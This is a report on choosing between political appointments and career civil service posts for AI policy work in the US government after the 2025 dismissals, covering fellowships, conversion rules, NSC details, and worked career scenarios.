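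The advice to stay was still reasonable for the person who asked. With almost four years' service and no leadership role, they had probably finished probation and were probably too junior for the June 2026 list. They had a good chance of keeping the job, though not necessarily of being listened to. The same advice would have been much riskier for someone hired in 2024, who could have lost the job within weeks.

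Many officials who did leave hope to return. D.C. Bar's *On the Move* describes FormerGov, a network that holds a weekly session in Washington where 30 to 50 former government lawyers work on their résumés and meet one another. One interviewee said people were already talking about "reconstituting the government" and would need to find the talent quickly. FedsForward, an online platform, also helps former officials find work, including back in government. Those hoping to return are counting on a later administration wanting to rebuild, which is plausible but depends on the next election.

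### Why the advice changed

The events of 2025 are the obvious cause of the new warnings about job security. General careers advisers mention dismissals, tougher probation or weaker legal protections. The link is less certain for 80,000 Hours, because its review doesn't explain why it now lists low job security as a drawback.

Shorter AI forecasts explain more of the advice about timing than the dismissals do. The November 2025 guide suggests working on AI earlier because the key decisions may come within three to five years. That advice would have been sensible even if nobody had lost a government job. The dismissals may have strengthened the case for it by making a slow climb through the civil service less attractive, but the guide doesn't make that argument.

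Little evidence suggests that having more outside jobs to choose from changed the advice. In 2023, 80,000 Hours already preferred a policy job at a leading AI company to a similarly senior one in Washington. It thought the companies mattered more to AI development in the near term and had fewer senior staff, so each senior employee would have more influence. It also expected people from these companies to move into government fairly easily.

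Collin Burns was removed from the AI testing centre in April 2026 because of his ties to Anthropic, which is a serious counterexample to that last expectation. The 2026 review still treats work at an AI company as a useful credential, but it doesn't repeat the general preference for company jobs. The choice of company now matters more than it seemed to in 2023, since a future administration may be hostile to one company and friendly with another.

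### How good the evidence is

No published study appears to compare what people achieved by each route. The advice rests mostly on the judgement of people who have worked in government or know those who have. 80,000 Hours says its 2026 review was based on a "medium-depth investigation". For the earlier article, it consulted many experts, including Ben Buchanan, later Biden's AI adviser, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic.

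These people were well informed, but many came from one small professional circle. The guides aren't fully independent either. 80,000 Hours sends readers to Horizon's website and recommends its fellowship, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

The interviews also leave out most people whose careers went badly. Most of the mid-level and senior officials who spoke to 80,000 Hours could give an example of a large positive impact, such as saving Americans hundreds of millions of dollars, but 80,000 Hours said it couldn't verify these stories. People who had left after five frustrating years at GS-12 would have told different stories. In the same article, 80,000 Hours predicted that the typical person working on AI policy would have little impact, and recommended the career because a few might have a large one.

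Figures from training programmes have a similar weakness. In a job advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which was preparing 35 new fellows for 2026, claimed a 100% placement rate for its more than 80 fellows since 2022. It also said that a large majority of alumni stay in policy and public service. These are good results, but Horizon chooses its fellows from a larger pool of applicants, and some might have found policy jobs anyway. The advertisement also doesn't separate people who went to agencies from those who went to Congress or think tanks.

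Staff of the Aspen Tech Policy Hub, another training programme, wrote in a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists that they had trained hundreds of science and technology fellows interested in political appointments. They knew of none who had got one except through networking. This supports the usual advice to build contacts early, but it doesn't show how many fellows won appointments or whether those who did had more influence than the rest.

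Academic research is mostly about how appointees affect agencies, rather than which career to choose. The University of Chicago Center for Effective Government reviews work on how the number of appointees affects an agency's performance and its responsiveness to the president, two goals that often conflict. David Lewis's study of programme scores is part of this research. Its findings can help a president choose who should run a programme, but they don't show which career will do more to reduce risks from AI.

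A better study could follow people qualified for both routes, such as applicants who narrowly won or missed a policy fellowship, and record their posts and the decisions they affected over ten years. Influence would still be hard to measure, because many officials contribute to every decision and some of the most useful work is stopping bad policies. Until someone does such a study, advisers are probably most reliable on practical matters such as how hiring works, where they have seen many candidates succeed or fail. They have had far less chance to test their ranking of the two routes.

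## Ways to keep both routes open

Someone who can't yet tell which route suits them can often postpone the choice or make one they can partly reverse. Every way of doing this means giving up time, money or influence, and several that looked safe before 2025 have since failed for people who relied on them.

### Technical expertise

Administrations of both parties need people who can test AI models for dangerous behaviour. The government's testing centre has done this work under both Biden and Trump. Companies and universities want the same skills, so an expert who loses a government job could work there instead.

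Technical expertise takes years of work to build and continued effort to keep current. Knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, and an official who spends five years away from technical work may no longer be able to judge a test result. 80,000 Hours considers political and relationship-building skills just as important as expertise in these jobs, and suggests that someone new to a part of Washington may need 20 to 30 informal conversations to find out where they fit.

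Expertise doesn't help if leaders distrust the place where someone gained it. Collin Burns knew the subject well but lost the testing centre's directorship because he had worked at Anthropic. A specialist who has worked at both a company and a university depends less on the reputation of either.

### Fellowships and fixed-term jobs

Nonpartisan fellowships, which usually last a year or two, offer a first job in policy to people who haven't worked on a campaign. The government also hires technologists directly for terms of six months to a few years, which the Tech Talent Project's *Federal Government Hiring Playbook* calls tours of duty. Several of the programmes the playbook recommends have since closed.

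| Programme | What it offers or offered | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellowship | Placements in agencies, Congress and think tanks | Took applications for its 2027 cohort |
| US Tech Force | Two-year federal jobs, mostly for early-career technologists | Recruiting |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | A year in an agency for experienced technologists | 80,000 Hours mentions it, but applicants should check that it has an open round |
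| Presidential Management Fellowship | Two years for people with recent graduate degrees | Trump ordered its end in February 2025 |
| 18F | Terms of up to four years on a federal software team | Closed in March 2025 |
| US Digital Service | Terms of up to four years in a White House technology unit | Became the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 |

OPM launched Tech Force in December 2025, after the mass departures. Newhouse (2026) pointed out in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that the Biden administration had also used technology recruiting programmes. The practice of hiring technical staff for short terms seems to survive a change of president better than any particular programme does. Most Tech Force jobs involve the government's own use of software and AI, so an applicant should ask whether a placement includes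 model testing or security.

A fixed-term appointment does not normally give competitive status, so someone who wants to stay usually has to compete against outside applicants for a permanent post. The term can also end early, as it did for many technologists hired in 2023 and 2024.

Temporary assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act avoid some of these problems. An agency can borrow a specialist from a university, a state government, a federally funded research centre or certain nonprofits for up to two years, full time or part time. The specialist keeps the outside job and needs no party ties. The Tech Talent Project warns that these assignments are hard to get without already knowing the team or going through a special programme. AI companies can't lend staff this way because the law doesn't cover businesses.

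### A detail to the White House

Career officials detailed to the National Security Council (NSC) typically stay one to two years, then return to their home agencies with a better understanding of how the White House works.

The order that sent about 160 NSC detailees home in January 2025 severely tested this arrangement. The chief of staff to Mike Waltz, the new national security adviser, told them in a two-minute call, and some lost their White House email soon afterwards (Fortune's *Trump staff sends 160 national security aides home*, 2025). Some of the incoming officials who questioned career staff about their politics had asked them weeks earlier to stay on (ABC News' *Incoming Trump team questioning civil servants at NSC about their loyalty*).

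Earlier presidents had kept more of the staff they inherited. In *The Purge*, Curlee (2026) recalls that most of Trump's career staff stayed for weeks or months after Biden took office in 2021, and that Trump kept about 50 Obama officials in 2017. She isn't a neutral observer, because she was the council's acting senior director for intelligence programmes until the White House removed her in April 2025. But the Associated Press independently reported the same number of people sent home.

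The detailees sent home in January lost access to the White House but kept their posts at agencies such as the State Department, the CIA and the FBI. Being chosen by the new leadership didn't protect people for long. The administration brought in its own detailees, including some who had served in Trump's first term, but in May 2025 it removed dozens of career staff it had hired itself.

The NSC also has fewer places than before. Curlee puts its policy staff at 186 at the end of Biden's term and below 50 by June 2025. She wants the next administration to restore it to between 100 and 200, which would create many openings for career staff in 2029. But she expects officials to be reluctant to volunteer.

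She also estimates that the work takes 12 to 18 months to learn, so an official on a one-year detail may leave before becoming fully useful. A two-year detail that began in early 2027 would end around the time the next president took office, so the official would already be due to return to their regular job.

### Think tanks and research centres

Federally funded research centres are independent organisations that do research for the government under contract. RAND, which is nonpartisan, operates four of them. Researchers at these centres can work on federal problems under presidents of either party, and agencies can bring them in temporarily under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Junior think tank jobs also give people time to publish and meet officials.

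The researcher gives up direct authority. 80,000 Hours describes the influence of think tanks as "lumpy", since a report may have no effect for years and then suddenly matter when Congress takes up the subject. Research centres also depend on federal contracts, so budget cuts can eliminate jobs there too.

A nonpartisan institution can still come to be seen as partisan. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped shape Biden's AI order and had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. A researcher may therefore want to work for different sponsors, including some that conservatives trust.

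### State government

80,000 Hours recommends California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington State for work on AI policy. States act faster than the federal government, and fewer people compete for the jobs. The list includes states run by each party, so conservatives and progressives can each find a state government that shares their outlook while the other party holds the White House.

The main danger is that Congress overrides state AI laws, as the draft Great American AI Act would in many cases. Someone who had spent three years enforcing one of those laws would lose the programme but would still have experience writing rules and dealing with AI companies. That experience is most useful for federal work on testing and incident reporting.

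### Staying out of party politics

People who want to keep both routes open give up the least by not donating to candidates and not posting about elections. A $100 donation, for example, will almost never change a federal race. Registering without a party is a bigger sacrifice in states where only party members can vote in primaries, so there is less reason to do it there.

People who want policy jobs need others to know their work, so complete silence would be a mistake. 80,000 Hours suggests writing publicly about AI policy. Someone undecided between the two tracks can do that by arguing for or against particular measures, such as mandatory testing, without attacking the politicians who propose them.

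Neutrality helps less when leaders want proof of loyalty. Waltz wanted NSC staff who were "100% aligned with the president's agenda", and a career official with no donations and no political posts hasn't shown that alignment. Someone who already has a partisan record should admit it when asked and explain why they can still do the job.

### Moving from an appointment to a career post

An appointee may move into a career post, a practice known as "burrowing in," but only by winning the job on merit. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) must approve the hire in advance. OPM began reviewing these moves year-round in 2010, having previously reviewed them only in the year before a presidential election. OPM Director Scott Kupor confirmed to CBS News in 2025 that the agency still reviews all requests to put current or recent appointees in career roles.

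According to OPM, the review covers anyone who held a political appointment in the five years before the job announcement closes. An appointee who leaves in January 2029 would therefore need approval for a career job advertised as late as January 2034. OPM promises a decision within 15 business days of receiving everything it needs. Its published list of covered appointments predates Schedule G, so a Schedule G appointee should get written advice from the agency first.

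OPM most often refuses these conversions because the agency seems to have designed the job for the appointee or unfairly limited the competition. The Congressional Research Service's *Political-to-Career Conversions (“Burrowing In”)* (2024) explains that an agency also must not remove a post's political duties just to let the appointee stay.

Few political appointees move into career jobs. A Government Accountability Office audit found that OPM approved 114 conversions between 2016 and January 2021, or about 23 a year, and denied roughly a fifth of requests. Agencies had made 23% of the conversions without asking OPM first, and ten of those hires were improper. In the last three and a half months of Biden's term, 19 appointees tried to convert and OPM approved 11, according to Government Executive's *All remaining DOGE staff are in political positions* (2025).

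The Partnership for Public Service's *From Political Appointee to Civil Servant* (2024) warns that an incoming president's supporters may be suspicious of appointees who have converted to career jobs, even lawfully. Someone who converts a few months before an inauguration will also usually be on probation when the new leaders arrive, and so easy to dismiss. An appointee who wants to stay in government would do better to apply openly, at least a year before the election, for a technical job whose duties existed before their appointment.

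### Moving from a career post to an appointment

A career employee who resigns to become a Schedule C appointee immediately loses the right to notice and appeal. The employee may keep eligibility for reinstatement, which lets an agency rehire a former career employee without a competition open to the public. People who completed three years of qualifying service normally keep this eligibility for life, as do those with veterans' preference. Others normally keep it for three years after leaving the career service.

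An agency still has to choose to hire someone who is eligible for reinstatement, but eligibility can spare a former appointee part of the burrowing-in process. OPM doesn't review the appointee's return if they are reinstated without competition at their previous grade or lower, though it does if they compete for a higher grade or a job with more room for promotion. Someone who left a GS-14 career job for an appointment could therefore return at GS-14 much more easily than at GS-15.

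Career members of the Senior Executive Service have a stronger safeguard. They are generally entitled to return after a presidential appointment outside the service if they apply within 90 days of leaving it and did not leave because of misconduct or neglect of duty.

According to OPM, an official's time in Schedule Policy/Career counts towards the three years for career tenure only if the official later returns to the competitive service. OPM also tells agencies to consult it before dismissing these officials and to give advance notice in most cases. Dismissal doesn't automatically bar them from other federal jobs.

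### Jason Matheny's career

Jason Matheny, who held appointments under Biden, has used several of these hedges. Before entering government, he worked at places including Oxford University, the World Bank and Princeton, and co-founded two biotechnology companies, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*. He rose to become director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' advanced research organisation, in 2015 under Obama and stayed into Trump's first term. He later founded CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

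Matheny next worked outside the executive branch, at CSET, and also served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In 2021 he joined Biden's White House with three titles, in the president's office, OSTP and the NSC (CSET). According to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), he led White House policy on technology and national security. He became RAND's president in July 2022 and still held the job in October 2026 (RAND press release, 2026).

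Matheny had built a reputation in nonpartisan work before he took a political job, so he entered the White House at a high level. He left for RAND, a nonpartisan institution, two and a half years before Biden's term ended. RAND has continued to work for the government under Trump.

His career is encouraging but unusual, and most people who plan a similar one won't run a research agency before they are 45. It also took place mainly before 2025, when moving between institutions was less risky. He hasn't returned to government since his appointment, and in 2026 conservative journalists were still criticising his White House hiring.

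### Spreading people across both parties

A field can hedge in a way one person can't, by having some people in each party and others in career posts. Each of them can then commit fully, which matters because both parties may distrust someone who tries to belong to both.

An example with invented numbers shows the advantage of splitting a group between the parties. Suppose each party governs half the time, and each person has a 0.2 chance of holding an appointment when their own party governs and no chance otherwise. If ten people join the same party, the chance that at least one is in office is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89, when that party governs and zero when it doesn't, for an average of 0.45. If five join each party, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67, whichever party governs. The average number in office is one in both cases.

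The split is better if a first AI safety specialist helps an administration more than a second would. That seems likely, since one knowledgeable adviser can at least warn colleagues about a bad proposal. Career officials also add continuity.

Organisations can help people who already hold different political views learn about AI and find jobs. They shouldn't assign people to parties. A progressive who joined the Republicans as part of a plan would have to mislead colleagues, and exposure would damage sincere conservatives in the field.

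### The dispute over Horizon's fellows

Helping to place people in government can look like an attempt to capture it, even when done openly. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of Horizon fellows working on AI policy in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and on the staff of two congressional committees. Critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from present harms, such as bias, to speculative catastrophes, and would favour licensing rules that could protect the largest AI companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

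Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions and that host offices choose the fellows and direct their work. Its defenders can add that Congress has hosted scientists on outside fellowships since the 1970s and that it had very few staff who understood AI.

These replies largely answer the charge that Horizon controls its fellows, but not the concern about selection, because a funder can influence policy just by choosing which experts to train. However, the coverage didn't establish that fellows had pushed policies against the wishes of the officials they worked for.

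More funders with different politics, placements in both parties' offices, and full disclosure of who pays would all reduce the problem. A fellow can also tell the host office about the funding before starting and stay out of decisions that directly affect the funder. A critic who thinks private money should never pay government staff would still object, which is reasonable. Congress could meet that objection by paying for more technical experts itself.

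### A computer science graduate with no party history

With only a bachelor's degree, this graduate would normally enter the civil service at GS-5 or GS-7, far below the officials who decide how to test models. A better first step is one or two years of technical work on AI testing or security at a university, research centre or company. That would raise the graduate's starting grade and keep open the possibility of a political appointment under either party.

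A candidate can keep both routes open by applying at the same time to Tech Force and to fellowships that don't require an advanced degree, and by making no political donations. A Tech Force place at the testing centre would be worth choosing over most outside jobs, but a place maintaining a payroll system wouldn't be.

If Congress passes the bill to establish the testing centre in law and double its budget, permanent jobs there would become safer and more plentiful, and the graduate should apply immediately. Without such a law, the graduate should decide by the end of 2027 whether to join a party, in time for the presidential campaigns.

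### A mid-career machine-learning engineer

Because the engineer can enter at a senior grade, a career or fixed-term post comes out ahead of waiting for an appointment in the worked comparison of influence over time. A technical job at the testing centre is the better first move, provided it includes a real say in which tests the centre runs. Few people there have recently built large models, and the engineer's knowledge is most valuable while it is fresh.

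Someone entering government can hedge by keeping a way back to technical work. Some tours of duty allow people to take leave from their usual employer, but leave from an AI company would create a conflict of interest for someone who tests that company's models. An engineer from such a company should resign and sell their shares. One who prefers to keep an outside job could first move to a university or a federally funded research centre, then work for the government on loan.

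If White House officials start changing test findings for political or commercial reasons, the engineer should leave. Staying would lend credibility to results the public couldn't trust, and a research centre could offer similar work with more freedom to publish.

### A GS-14 at NIST

NIST pays many of its staff in broad bands instead of GS grades, so this official's post may only be equivalent to a GS-14. A technical official probably still has full protection against dismissal, and should keep the post while looking for a detail of a year or two. BIS and OSTP are better prospects than the NSC, which has shrunk. A detail would teach the official how export rules or White House strategies are made, with little risk to the permanent job.

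Career tenure would make it possible for the official to return to the civil service after a political appointment, so before accepting a promotion, the official should check whether the new post is in Schedule Policy/Career. *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (Wagner, 2026) reports that agencies have begun to advertise posts as belonging to the schedule or planned for it. Asking the personnel office is safer than relying on published lists, because outsiders have struggled to work out the June order's full scope from scant documentation (Wagner, 2026, *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*).

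A competitive service employee can't try a Schedule Policy/Career post on a temporary promotion and then go back. OPM doesn't allow these promotions, even if the employee agrees in writing.

The official should change the plan if they receive notice that their own post is moving into the schedule. Job security would then be a much weaker reason to refuse an appointment with more influence. The official could also use competitive status to transfer to a protected technical job, and should start looking before any conflict with new leaders.

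### A congressional staffer whose party is out of power

The best move depends on which branch the staffer's party has lost. Democrats have no access to the White House until at least January 2029, but they are about to take control of both chambers of Congress. A Democratic staffer should therefore stay in Congress and seek a job on a committee that handles AI, such as Senate Commerce or House Science, where staff do more of the drafting than in a member's personal office.

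The Democrat can hedge by working closely with Republican staff on model testing, where the parties' aims overlap, and by building contacts at a nonpartisan research centre. The plan would be worth reconsidering when a serious presidential candidate asks for help with AI policy, because joining the campaign would then offer a better chance of an appointment in 2029 than another two years on a committee.

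A Republican is in nearly the opposite position, since the party is losing Congress but has the White House for two more years, so the better first move is to look for an appointment now. In September, *Trump is staffing up agencies with political appointees* (Newhouse, 2026) reported high turnover among appointees who don't need Senate confirmation, so posts should keep opening up.

The Republican can hedge by maintaining a relationship with a committee or think tank that would hire them back. The plan should change if, by mid-2028, the party seems likely to lose the presidency, because a loss would leave thousands of appointees looking for work at the same time.

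A career post isn't an easy fallback for either staffer. Congressional staff who lost their jobs could once enter the civil service without open competition, but Congress repealed that privilege in 1995. A staffer who has worked only in Congress can apply for a career post without going through OPM's review of former appointees, preferably while still employed.
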